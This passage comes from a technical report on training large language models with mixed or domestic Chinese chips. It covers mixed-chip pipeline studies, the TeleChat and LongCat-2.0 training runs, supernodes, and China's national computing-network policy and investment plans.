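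Tang and colleagues also put the chips with the most memory in the earliest stages, which have to keep intermediate results for more microbatches at once. Each stage stores these results until the backward pass returns to it.

Another approach is to divide the data unevenly instead of the layers. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds several pipelines and gives the faster ones more text in each step. This divides the work much more finely, because a training step may contain thousands of sequences, whereas moving one layer into or out of a five-layer stage changes that stage's work by 20 percent. A pipeline that receives more sequences also needs no extra memory, because it processes them in microbatches of the same size.

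Yu and colleagues' system trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as two earlier planners that divide layers. The tests used clusters of up to 1,024 Huawei chips, and each cluster mixed two versions of the Ascend 910B. Pipelines that work on different data have to add up their gradients at the end of each step. Chips from one maker can do this with a shared library, but chips from different makers need the slow operation that Wang and colleagues had to work around.

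### Missing operations and different rounding

Training software builds a model from a few hundred basic operators, such as multiplying matrices or looking up a token in a table. Each chipmaker has to write its own version of each operator. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Huawei's Ascend 910B supported 17 percent fewer operators than Nvidia's H200. Some missing operators caused an error, while others ran on the server's CPU without warning, which can be far slower.

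Newer model designs make this worse because they need newer operators. In *Every FLOP Counts*, Ant Group's Ling Team (2025) reported that operators for mixture-of-experts models were missing on some platforms or behaved inconsistently. The usual remedy is a layer of software between the training program and the chipmakers' libraries. Tang and colleagues' layer defines more than 300 standard operators, and someone has to connect each new chip to them and check the results.

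Even when every operator is available, different chips can give slightly different answers. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A matrix multiplication contains many such sums, and chipmakers order and round them differently.

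Nvidia's own chips also differ in how they do arithmetic. The V100, A100 and H100 accumulate sums with 24, 25 and 26 bits of precision respectively, according to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026). *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) notes that the units that compute these sums in Nvidia chips generally follow no numerical standard. Mixing A100s with H20s therefore causes some numerical mismatch even without Chinese chips.

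Wen and colleagues ran 100,000 artificial models on chips from several makers and compared the outputs with those from Nvidia's. AMD's chip matched Nvidia's in 99.8 percent of cases, and Huawei's chip did so in 95 percent. But faulty operators caused some of the disagreements, and the artificial models combined operators at random, which is a harsher test than running an ordinary language model.

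In a more relevant comparison, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model on the same data for 300 steps on each of four chip types and on the Nvidia A100. At each step, they calculated the difference between each chip's loss and the A100's as a percentage of the A100's loss, then averaged it over the run. The averages ranged from 0.39 to 1.22 percent, below the 1.5 percent they had set as acceptable.

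Three hundred steps is a short test, though. The Ling Team warned that small precision errors can build up over a long run and lead to considerably different results. *SIGMA* (2025), on training with a new accelerator, describes instabilities that stayed hidden for tens of thousands of steps before the loss suddenly diverged. Flaws in the model and training recipe caused those instabilities, but a short test could also miss numerical errors that build up slowly.

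A stricter remedy is to make the chips produce identical results. *CertiSum* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on Nvidia's GB200 and, separately, on AMD's MI350X. All parameters matched to the last bit because both runs used the same definitions of the arithmetic. Exact matching makes faults much easier to find, since any difference is an error. The test did not include Chinese chips.

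### HETHUB's 768 accelerators

An early large test came from the company Infinigence-AI, Tsinghua University and several partners, including China Mobile's research institute. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) describes training models of up to 140 billion parameters on 768 accelerators, 128 from AMD and 640 of an unnamed type, "A". The two types exchanged data over ordinary Ethernet at 25 Gbit/s, an eighth of the speed of the links between accelerators of the same type.

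HETHUB has three main parts. A communicator carries data between chips of different makes, either through the servers' processors or directly. A performance predictor measures how fast each type of chip runs parts of the model on a small cluster, then simulates a full training step on a larger one. An automatic planner searches for the way to divide the model that gives the shortest predicted time. It first splits the layers unevenly between the chip types, then applies data parallelism within each type and tensor parallelism within each server. The predictor's results are simulated, but Xu and colleagues measured the training speeds on real hardware.

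In training a 70-billion-parameter model, AMD chips sustained 93.81 trillion operations per second each in an all-AMD cluster, and A chips sustained 48.08 in a cluster of their own. A mixed cluster with no efficiency loss would have averaged 55.7 per chip. The actual mixed cluster reached at most 51.11, or 91.75 percent of that. In one test, the uneven split reduced the time for a training step from 507 to 412 milliseconds.

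The best result in the paper's summary, 97.49 percent, comes from a cluster of 120 servers with AMD chips and another unnamed type, "C", not from the 768 accelerators mentioned just before it. Type C was probably Huawei's Ascend, since it used a library called HCCL. Nvidia chips were used only in a two-server test with type A chips, and that test reached 97.54 percent.

Even the 91.75 percent figure makes the mixed cluster look somewhat better than it was, because most of the cluster's capacity came from the A chips. The 640 A chips alone could have sustained about 30,800 trillion operations per second. Adding 128 AMD chips raised the total to 39,300. That gain was only 71 percent of what the AMD chips could have sustained in their own cluster, although 128 more A chips would have added less.

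Xu and colleagues listed numerical accuracy as a third challenge of mixed training, along with communication and planning, but did not try to solve it. They reported speeds but no finished model.

### H2 and the 104 percent result

Tang and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, went further in 2025 by training a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 real chips, 256 each of four types. They don't name the chips' makers, which are probably mostly Chinese. They used Nvidia's A100 only for comparison, so this test did not mix Nvidia and Chinese chips. The table shows each type's speed when a cluster of 256 chips of that type trained the same model.

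| Chip | Peak speed compared with an A100 | Memory (gigabytes) | Tokens per second per chip | Average difference in loss from the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 | 136.9 | 0.39% |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 | 143.7 | 0.48% |
| C | under 0.5 times | 32 | 46.2 | 0.58% |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 | 99.5 | 1.22% |

Together, the four separate clusters would process about 109,000 tokens per second. The mixed cluster reached 104 percent of that when each step contained 8 million tokens, four times as many as in the separate clusters. With the same 2 million tokens per step, it reached 77 percent.

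A result above 100 percent is possible because some chips had too little memory to train efficiently alone. Type D has the highest peak speed but little memory, so it had to keep some of its data in the server's main memory. By a rough calculation, it reached only 10 to 13 percent of its peak speed. In the mixed cluster, chips with more memory could take the stages that need more. The 104 percent therefore partly reflects a weak baseline, and an owner whose chips already train well alone should expect a lower figure.

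The 77 percent result probably understates how well the mixed cluster performed, because a larger cluster of identical chips would also lose speed if the batch didn't grow. Still, adding type D chips to a mixed cluster of the other three types, at 2 million tokens per step, raised throughput by only 38 percent of what the D chips had achieved alone, compared with 89 percent when the batch grew with the cluster.

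At its fastest, the whole cluster matched about 170 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. The test shows that software can coordinate four makes of chip at this scale. Tang and colleagues measured speed and did not report training a model to completion on the mixed cluster.

### Tests with Nvidia chips

The evidence on mixing Nvidia chips with others comes from smaller clusters. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on A800s and an unnamed vendor's chips. With one server of each make, a training step took 7.6 percent longer than on two Nvidia servers. With two of each, throughput was 56 percent higher than on two Nvidia servers and 64 percent higher than on two of the other make. That is about 80 percent of the combined throughput of the two pairs running separately. Wang and colleagues did not test four Nvidia servers, so it is unclear how much of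 the loss came from mixing chips and how much from spreading a small model over more of them.

In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues used eight Nvidia H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs, giving the Nvidia chips slightly more layers. The mixed system reached 98 percent of the Nvidia-only throughput with one model and 94 percent with another. These figures are presumably per GPU, since the mixed system had twice as many GPUs as the Nvidia-only one. The AMD chips alone reached about 97 and 92 percent, so the two chips were easy to balance. The loss curves overlapped closely over 500 steps.

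In the 2,000 km test, Purple Mountain Laboratories combined Nvidia H20s with Iluvatar's BI150 cards. It also changed the pipeline, so the result can't isolate the effect of mixing chips.

### What the platform operators announced

China Mobile claimed in April 2025 that its mixed-training technology worked with chips from five vendors and had a training "speedup ratio" of 94.5 percent, according to China Electronics News. The technology splits tasks unevenly, as HETHUB does. The announcement does not give the number of chips, the model or the baseline. If the ratio means throughput divided by the combined speed of the separate clusters, 94.5 percent is within the range that Xu and colleagues measured.

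DeepLink, the Shanghai laboratory's chip software team, has published more evidence, because its open-source code includes Tang and colleagues' operator layer. An April 2026 announcement, reported by Huanqiu, described a DeepLink platform for training and running models on mixed chips. The platform uses a common communication protocol, and chipmakers supposedly have to adapt their products to it only once. The announcement included no new measurements. Baidu also advertises mixed-chip training on its Baige cloud platform.

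### Released models

Ant Group's Ling-Plus, released in 2025, comes closest to a documented case of mixing Nvidia and Chinese chips in one run. Ant trained the 290-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens, using five types of hardware. The Ling Team did not name the chips, but three match the speed and memory of Nvidia's A100, H100 and H20, or of their export versions. A fourth has specifications close to those Yu and colleagues give for the Ascend 910B2. Ant estimated that lower-specification hardware cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by 20 percent, from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan.

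However, the Ling Team mainly describes moving training jobs from one platform to another. A model can train on its first trillion tokens with Nvidia chips and its next trillion with Huawei chips, without the two working on the same step. This avoids the problems of communicating between different chips and splitting work unevenly among them, though the operators and arithmetic still have to match across platforms. The team also used a form of two-level training suited to chips of unequal speed, but did not say whether chips from different makers ever trained Ling-Plus at the same time.

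Ant's later trillion-parameter model, Ling-1T, is not a clearer example. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives a baseline for the model's training speed on 2,016 Nvidia Hopper GPUs.

### Whether mixing is worth the trouble

Mixing chips lets an owner train a model too large for its stock of any one type. The owner can keep using old Nvidia chips after it can no longer buy more, and can start a new run before any one supplier has delivered enough chips for it. Mixing can also make better use of chips with different strengths, as in H2, where some chips had spare memory and others were faster.

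The old chips could instead run smaller training jobs, or serve users of finished models, without any loss from mixing. The Ling Team noted that high-performance chips are already in heavy demand for serving users at peak times. Mixing makes sense only if one large job is worth more than the separate smaller ones.

The gain also depends on how many old Nvidia chips are available. Adding 1,000 A800s to a run on 10,000 domestic chips of similar speed would increase its capacity by at most 10 percent, but the engineers would have to solve almost the same problems as if they were mixing equal numbers of each.

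Solving those problems takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues' communication library has more than 30,000 lines of code. Hu and colleagues' training runs often froze during development, even though AMD's and Nvidia's libraries offer similar commands. Each new chip or software version can require more testing.

Even with uneven splitting, the run also still depends on its slowest part. *Poseidon* (2026) notes that updates all the chips make together have to wait for the slowest device. A plan based on normal speeds becomes unbalanced when a chip overheats or a link slows down, and if the servers with one make of chip fail, the servers with the other make have to stop too.

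## Models trained in single clusters of Chinese chips

A developer with enough chips of one kind at one site needs neither long-distance links nor mixed hardware. China Telecom has trained its TeleChat language models this way on thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 chips, which it calls domestic but does not identify. By a rough calculation, training LongCat-2.0 took seven times as much computation as Shanghai AI Laboratory's nine-cluster run.

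### China Telecom's 2024 announcement

In 2024, China Telecom's AI institute announced two models trained entirely on Chinese chips: TeleChat2-115B, an open model with 115 billion parameters, and an unnamed model with 1 trillion. The institute called this "total self-sufficiency" in training large models, as Jiang reported in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*. The institute said it used tens of thousands of chips but did not name their maker, although China Telecom was already a partner of Huawei.

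The institute's engineers later identified the chips as Huawei's Ascend and the site as a China Telecom computing center in Shanghai, in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They gave a smaller number of chips than the announcement, up to 8,000. The announcement may have counted chips used for both models, or the difference may come from translation, since Chinese companies call a cluster of about this size a "ten-thousand-card" cluster.

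Wang and colleagues describe only models with 35 and 115 billion parameters. It is still unknown how many tokens the trillion-parameter model of 2024 was trained on, how long the run lasted, or how good the result was.

### How well the Ascend cluster ran

The institute had trained the first TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s. It trained TeleChat2-115B on Ascend chips, using 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times the compute of the nine-cluster run. If each chip had a peak rate of about 350 trillion operations per second, training would have taken about three and a half months on 6,144 chips at the reported utilization.

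Every chip had a 200 Gbit/s port, and the network could carry traffic from all of them at full speed. For 6,144 chips, that is about 1,200 Tbit/s, compared with 3.2 Tbit/s on the link in China Telecom's 500 km trial.

Utilization still fell slightly as the cluster grew, partly because Wang and colleagues kept each batch to between 4 and 8 million tokens early in training. Adding copies of the pipeline therefore left each copy with fewer microbatches and more idle time.

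The engineers reduced this idle time with interleaved scheduling. In an ordinary pipeline of eight stages, the first stage holds the first eighth of the layers. With interleaving, each stage holds several smaller chunks from different parts of the model, so the first chunk finishes sooner and the next stage can start earlier. With *v* chunks per stage, the formula for the idle share changes to:

idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*vm* + *p* − 1)

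As before, *p* is the number of stages and *m* is the number of microbatches. The table applies the formula to three of the setups that Wang and colleagues measured, assuming one sequence per microbatch.

| Chips | Microbatches per pipeline | Chunks per stage | Calculated idle share | Measured utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | 1 | 30% | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 2 | 30% | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 3 | 23% | 34.1% |

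Without interleaving, the 4,096 chips would have been idle 47 percent of the time. According to the formula, adding a third chunk should have raised utilization from 33.8 to nearly 38 percent by reducing idle time, but utilization reached only 34.1 percent. More chunks require more transfers between stages, and a larger cluster has more gradients to combine. This extra work probably canceled most of the gain.

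Even so, 34 percent is about twice the rough average of 16 percent for the nine-cluster run, and not far below the 38 to 41 percent that Meta reached with Llama 3. The first comparison is a little unfair, because the 16 percent covers 33 days on mixed hardware, including interruptions, while Wang and colleagues measured particular set-ups.

Hardware failures were the main cause of interruptions. Wang and colleagues counted 184 hardware failures, including 36 in the optical modules that connect cables to the network and 33 in the chips' fast memory. After inspections improved and restarts became faster, they reported that core hardware failed once every four days on average and that the cluster was available more than 99 percent of the time. The longest training stretch without an interruption was 12 days. At one failure every four days, 184 failures would take about two years, so most of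 them must have happened earlier in the run or in parts that the average leaves out. The engineers also complained that error codes were hard to interpret and that they had no good tools for finding the faulty machine.

The resulting model was competitive with open Chinese models of 2024. Before it was trained to follow instructions, it beat Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B on 8 of 19 tests in the institute's own evaluation. It was stronger in mathematics and weaker in programming. But the scores depend heavily on how the tests are run. Wang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-72B at 77.2 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, while the Shanghai laboratory measured it at 85.0 percent.

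### Checking the arithmetic on new chips

For the next generation, the institute worked with Huawei on three mixture-of-experts models, with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team prepared the chips and software for these runs.

Engineers first had to make sure that the Ascend chips computed correct results. In a mixed-chip run, different chips have to produce consistent results throughout training, but in a cluster with only one type of chip, engineers need to compare results mainly before the run, when they move their software from another platform or change how they divide the model across chips.

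The engineers first tested individual operators by running each one on an Ascend chip and then on an ordinary processor, usually with higher precision, and comparing the results. They allowed larger differences for operators with more additions, because rounding errors build up. For 32-bit numbers, the limit rose from 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.008 for 200,000. For 16-bit numbers, it rose from 0.004 to 0.2. Tests with limits this wide will catch a broken operator but could miss a small error that is always in the same direction.

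Extreme inputs caused false alarms. One operator multiplies a series of numbers, and its backward pass uses division. When one of the numbers was almost zero, the division magnified harmless rounding errors enough for the operator to fail the test. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded very small values from the test inputs. This makes the test more useful for finding programming mistakes, but it no longer covers such values, which can still occur in real training.

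The engineers then tested whole models, starting with a tiny one on a single chip and comparing its loss with that on another platform. If the losses matched, they added chips, parallelism and parameters until a difference appeared, then compared intermediate results to find where it began.

In one project on thousands of chips, runs in two software frameworks had the same first loss but diverged after the backward pass. The cause was the software rather than the chips' arithmetic. The frameworks differed in how they applied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Once the engineers fixed this, the loss curves matched.

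They used the same method on a separate test cluster whenever they changed the parallel layout. A new layout can introduce its own errors. For example, when several chips share a layer, the software may fail to divide the loss by the number of chips, which makes the gradients too large.

Liu and colleagues' method is a sensible way to find faults. But they do not report how closely the final curves matched or for how many steps, so readers can't judge how accurate the finished training was.

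### Moving tokens between experts

A mixture-of-experts model creates traffic between chips that TeleChat2 didn't have. Each such layer in the largest TeleChat3 model contains 384 experts, small networks that specialize during training, and each token uses only eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Engineers usually place the experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. Every layer with experts then has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and return the results.

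In the simplest method, each chip sends tokens directly to the chips that hold their experts. This does not distinguish between the fast links that join the eight Ascend chips in a server and the slower network between servers. If 16 chips in two servers share the experts, a token routed to eight experts has, on average, four of them on the other server, so four copies of the token may cross the slower network.

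Liu and colleagues replaced this with three steps:

1. The servers exchange all their tokens, so that each token crosses the slow network once.
2. Each server keeps only the tokens that its own experts need.
3. The chips inside each server pass these tokens to one another over the fast links.

A method that sends every token to both servers raised training throughput by about 15 percent with experts spread over 16 chips. This wastes little, because a token routed to eight experts will almost always use some on each server. The method would work less well with experts spread over many servers, because most servers would receive tokens that none of their experts would process.

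The engineers then overlapped much of the remaining traffic with other work by splitting the data into several streams. The chips could compute on one stream while another was in transit, and one stream could use the network between servers while another used the links inside them. Expert traffic fell from 30 to 5 percent of all communication time. If other communication stayed the same, total communication time fell by about a quarter, but Liu and colleagues don't give the effect on training speed.

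Combining interleaved scheduling with alternating forward and backward passes allowed chips to send data for one microbatch while computing on another, which raised training speed by about 10 percent. For long texts, samples were redistributed so that no chip got too many long documents, which need more computing per token than short ones.

### Choosing a parallel layout

Engineers have to choose how many copies of the model to run, how many pipeline stages to use, how many chips to split each layer across and how many chips share the experts. They also have to choose which layers go in each stage and which results to recompute instead of storing. These choices affect one another. For example, adding pipeline stages saves memory but increases idle time.

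Liu and colleagues estimate that specialists need about seven days to find a good layout by hand, including hour-long trials on thousands of chips. Their software does it in half a day. It lists the possible combinations, estimates the memory and time each would need, and discards the poor ones. For the best candidates, it uses integer linear programming, a mathematical method for choosing whole-number quantities under fixed limits, to assign layers to stages and decide what to recompute. Only the final candidates need to be tested on real chips.

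On 4,096 chips, the software's layout took 39.97 seconds per training step, 0.3 percent less than the 40.08 seconds for the better of two layouts designed by hand. The time the software saves for engineers and chips is a much larger benefit than this gain in speed.

### Faults in the cluster's settings

A power-saving feature slowed the Ascend chips during training. It lowers a chip's clock speed when the workload appears light, which can happen when the chip runs many very short operations. Mixture-of-experts models use many such operations to send tokens to experts and collect the results. Changing this setting in the chips' built-in software raised throughput by 25 to 30 percent on 4,096 chips, more than any of the scheduling improvements did.

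Monitoring programs on the servers' CPUs also slowed training by occasionally interrupting the processes that gave the AI chips their instructions. Reserving CPU cores for training improved performance by 1 to 2 percent in small tests and 10 to 15 percent in large ones, where one slow server delays more chips. Changing how the servers managed memory access added another 3 to 5 percent.

If these three gains multiply, the tuned cluster ran about 40 to 57 percent faster than before tuning. New Chinese chips may therefore perform well below their specifications at first, and their owners may be able to raise performance considerably without buying more chips.

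### What TeleChat3 leaves open

Liu and colleagues trained the trillion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. They claim high utilization and near-linear scaling but give no percentage for either. Utilization can't be calculated from the 40-second step time without the length of the training texts. They also report no benchmark scores. In January 2026, KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* described the TeleChat3 models as still behind leading US models.

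The 105-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to a post on the website of MindSpore, the Huawei software used for the training. It uses only 4.7 billion parameters per token, so its training took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 6 percent of the total for TeleChat2-115B. The largest TeleChat3 model uses roughly 35 billion parameters per token, judging by the sizes of its layers. Even with 15 trillion tokens, it would have needed less than half as much computing as TeleChat2-115B, so its trillion parameters are poor evidence of a record-sized training run.

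China Telecom seems to have trained each of these models at a single site. Wang and colleagues name one center in Shanghai, and RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* places the TeleChat3 training in the city's Lingang district. Liu and colleagues describe links inside and between servers but no second datacenter. China Telecom has tested training over 500 km of fiber but has apparently not used it for its own flagship models.

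### LongCat-2.0 and the 50,000 chips

Meituan launched LongCat-2.0 on June 30, 2026 and released its weights on July 6. The company described it as the first trillion-parameter model trained and run on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

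| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Chips | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | 10 trillion | up to 8,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| TeleChat3, 105 billion parameters | 4.7 billion | over 15 trillion | not given | 4 × 10²³ |
| TeleChat3, 1,119 billion parameters | about 35 billion | not given | 8,192 | unknown |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | over 50,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

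Meituan's own documents are less explicit about the chips than the news coverage. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose) and gives neither a maker nor a number. Nugraha (2026) quotes the launch post's figure of over 50,000 ASICs in *LongCat 2.0*, a review for the software company eesel, but found no mention of China or domestic chips in the post. The claim that the chips were Chinese comes from the company's statements to the press, such as the one cited in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

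Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported that three Chinese chip companies, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX, quickly confirmed that their hardware supports Meituan's model. Their confirmations are about running the finished model, so they don't show who made the chips that trained it.

Huawei is still the most likely supplier. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the launch post, notes that Meituan acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's communication library. It also describes groups of up to 48 machines on one fast network. With eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. According to the launch post, the chips have much less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800. Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than 80 gigabytes, but it consists of two processors with 64 gigabytes each,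 and Meituan may have counted each processor as a chip. If so, the 50,000 chips would be only 25,000 910Cs.

Nugraha also found that the post contradicts itself by mentioning "tens of thousands" of superpods elsewhere. The figure of 50,000 chips, which would fill about 130 superpods, is far more believable, because even 10,000 superpods of 384 chips each would contain almost 4 million chips.

The run lasted more than a month, according to Tabbit, and Meituan reports using millions of accelerator-days. Fifty thousand chips provide 1.5 million accelerator-days in 30 days and 2 million in 40. Dividing the run's total FLOP by these figures gives an average of 58 to 78 trillion operations per second per chip. The newsletter xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, puts utilization above 30 percent. Both figures can be right only if each chip's peak rate is below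 about 260 trillion operations per second, which is slow for an Ascend. Perhaps many chips were idle for part of the run, or the utilization figure describes only its best stretches. That figure may also include the extra computation that long texts require, which the rough FLOP total leaves out.

Meituan reports that training never went so wrong that its engineers had to roll back to an earlier version of the model. This is a useful sign of numerical accuracy, since errors that build up slowly had over 35 trillion tokens to appear. According to Tabbit, the engineers made the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that repeated calculations gave identical results, and checked for bits that had flipped by accident. They also automated fault handling and cut the failure rate by more than 70 percent, but the summary doesn't give the rate itself.

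Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (August 2026) describes one component, which lets each token attend to only a selected part of the preceding text. Its experiments used two smaller LongCat models.

The finished model is easier to judge because anyone can download it. LongCat-2.0 scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released four months earlier, on six of Meituan's ten tests. It scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on seven, including all three programming tests. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software problems, LongCat-2.0 solved 59.5 percent and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent. Meituan ran many of the tests itself and took other scores from its competitors' reports, so small differences mean little. Nugraha collected opinions from users, some of whom called the model a dependable workhorse while others found it much weaker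 than its scores suggested. Still, a model close to the best American models of early 2026 is much stronger evidence of successful training than a throughput figure.

### Supernodes

Each group of 48 machines is a supernode, also called a superpod, in which many chips share one very fast local network. In China Telecom's TeleChat clusters, only the eight chips in each server had such links. A supernode links hundreds of chips this way, so engineers can spread tensor or expert parallelism over many servers without relying on the slower network that joins the rest of the cluster.

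The trillion-parameter TeleChat3 model shows how much network speed can matter. Each layer outputs 5,120 numbers per token, or about 10 kilobytes. Sending a token to eight experts and returning the results, forward and backward through 61 layers, moves about 20 megabytes. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second can process nearly 500 tokens per second. If all the experts are on other servers, the chip has to send about 76 Gbit/s, which keeps a 200 Gbit/s port busy 38 percent of the time. On a network ten times as fast, the same traffic would keep the port busy less than 4 percent of the time.

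Supernodes also help when each chip has little memory. Training requires storing gradients and other values as well as the parameters, typically about 16 bytes per parameter in all. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 25.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each. Engineers can also spread these values over an ordinary cluster, but the chips then fetch more of them over slower links.

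Supernodes help weaker chips most because batch size is limited. A developer who needs three slow chips to replace one fast one has to divide the same batch among three times as many chips. If the extra chips run more copies of the model, each copy gets too few microbatches, as happened with TeleChat2. A supernode lets the developer use more chips for each copy instead.

According to Tabbit, supernodes raised LongCat-2.0's pretraining throughput by about 30 percent. The launch post gave a total improvement of over 35 percent from all of Meituan's optimizations, so either supernodes account for nearly all of it or the two figures have different baselines.

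Mixture-of-experts models remain difficult to train in single clusters of Chinese chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix384, and lists traffic between experts among the main demands on the system, along with memory and irregular calculations. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers reached 30.0 percent utilization in an earlier run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This was slightly less than Wang and colleagues achieved with TeleChat2-115B, which has a simpler design with no traffic between experts.

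A supernode also can't make the chips more efficient. Matching the performance of fewer, faster chips still takes more electricity, cables and optical modules, which were already the most common source of hardware failures in the TeleChat2 cluster.

### Larger sites, built and planned

Chinese companies want clusters of well over 50,000 chips. The chip designer Moore Threads and JD Cloud, the cloud business of the retailer JD.com, plan a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The computer maker Sugon has announced a system of 100,000 accelerator cards, and the AI developer Z.ai has announced a 1-gigawatt datacenter. A gigawatt would power half a million chips, assuming each chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking.

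These figures are a poor guide to computing capacity without the type of chip. If each chip had the peak rate of 350 trillion operations per second assumed for TeleChat2, 100,000 of them would have the capacity of about 35,000 Nvidia H100s.

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is already built and is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacenter in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones need more energy for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the main obstacle.

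## The national computing network

China was planning a national system of datacenters before the United States restricted AI chips. Current policy uses the term *suanliwang*, or computing network, for datacenters that the state wants to link and schedule as a shared resource. Such a network could in principle let a developer use idle chips anywhere in the country. So far it mostly helps customers find and rent computing power at a single site.

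### Policy from 2021 to 2026

The early plans dealt with ordinary datacenters. In the 2021 plan for national hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, officials wanted a better balance between regions and already warned against a rush to build that would leave supply and demand mismatched.

The East Data West Computing project began in early 2022, some months before the first US chip rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, and other ministries approved eight hubs and planned ten datacenter clusters. In this policy, a cluster is a district with many datacenters, not a set of chips on one fast network. Four of the hubs are in regions with heavy demand: around Beijing, in the Yangtze delta, around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and around Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud planned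 to use Inner Mongolia and Guizhou for storage, backups and offline analysis, and the busier regions for services such as video and online shopping.

AI became more prominent in October 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). They aimed for more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, or 1,000 petaFLOP per second. They also set limits on network delay, including 5 milliseconds between important facilities in the hubs. They were more cautious about scheduling, asking the industry only to "explore" a multi-level platform and "gradually realize" scheduling across regions and chip types.

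In December 2023, the NDRC, the new National Data Administration and three other authorities issued opinions on an integrated national network. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023), a preliminary system was due by the end of 2025. Huanqiu reported that, according to a National Data Administration official, city, provincial and regional scheduling platforms would connect into one national system. Later projects most often cite the opinions' instruction to explore ways of jointly scheduling computing power across different owners, architectures and locations.

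Another action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, has nearer-term and more practical goals. By 2026, computing resources should have common standards and identifiers, and the leading companies' public computing power should be connected. By 2028, standardized connections should reach most public computing power in the country.

The network is now part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. A top-level decision in April 2026 placed it among "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The layout has grown to eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply.

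### The $295 billion plan

On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on datacenters over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and connect them by 2028. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds.

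Bloomberg's anonymous sources described early discussions whose details could change. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance did not comment. The report is therefore evidence of what officials were considering in June, not of an approved budget.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already used the figure of 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, when they projected the total investment that new guidelines on data infrastructure would bring about. The matching totals and periods suggest that both figures describe much the same program. But the earlier figure was a projection of total investment, while the later one was for a spending plan that the state would mostly finance, and only the later account includes the 80 percent share for domestic technology.

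Bloomberg's figure comes to about $60 billion a year. Trivium China compared this with the $760 billion that large US cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. The comparison understates the Chinese effort, because Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and building a datacenter costs less in China. Even so, the difference is more than tenfold. The domestic share would also make the pace of building depend on how many chips Huawei and its rivals can make.

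### What the 2,185 exaflops include

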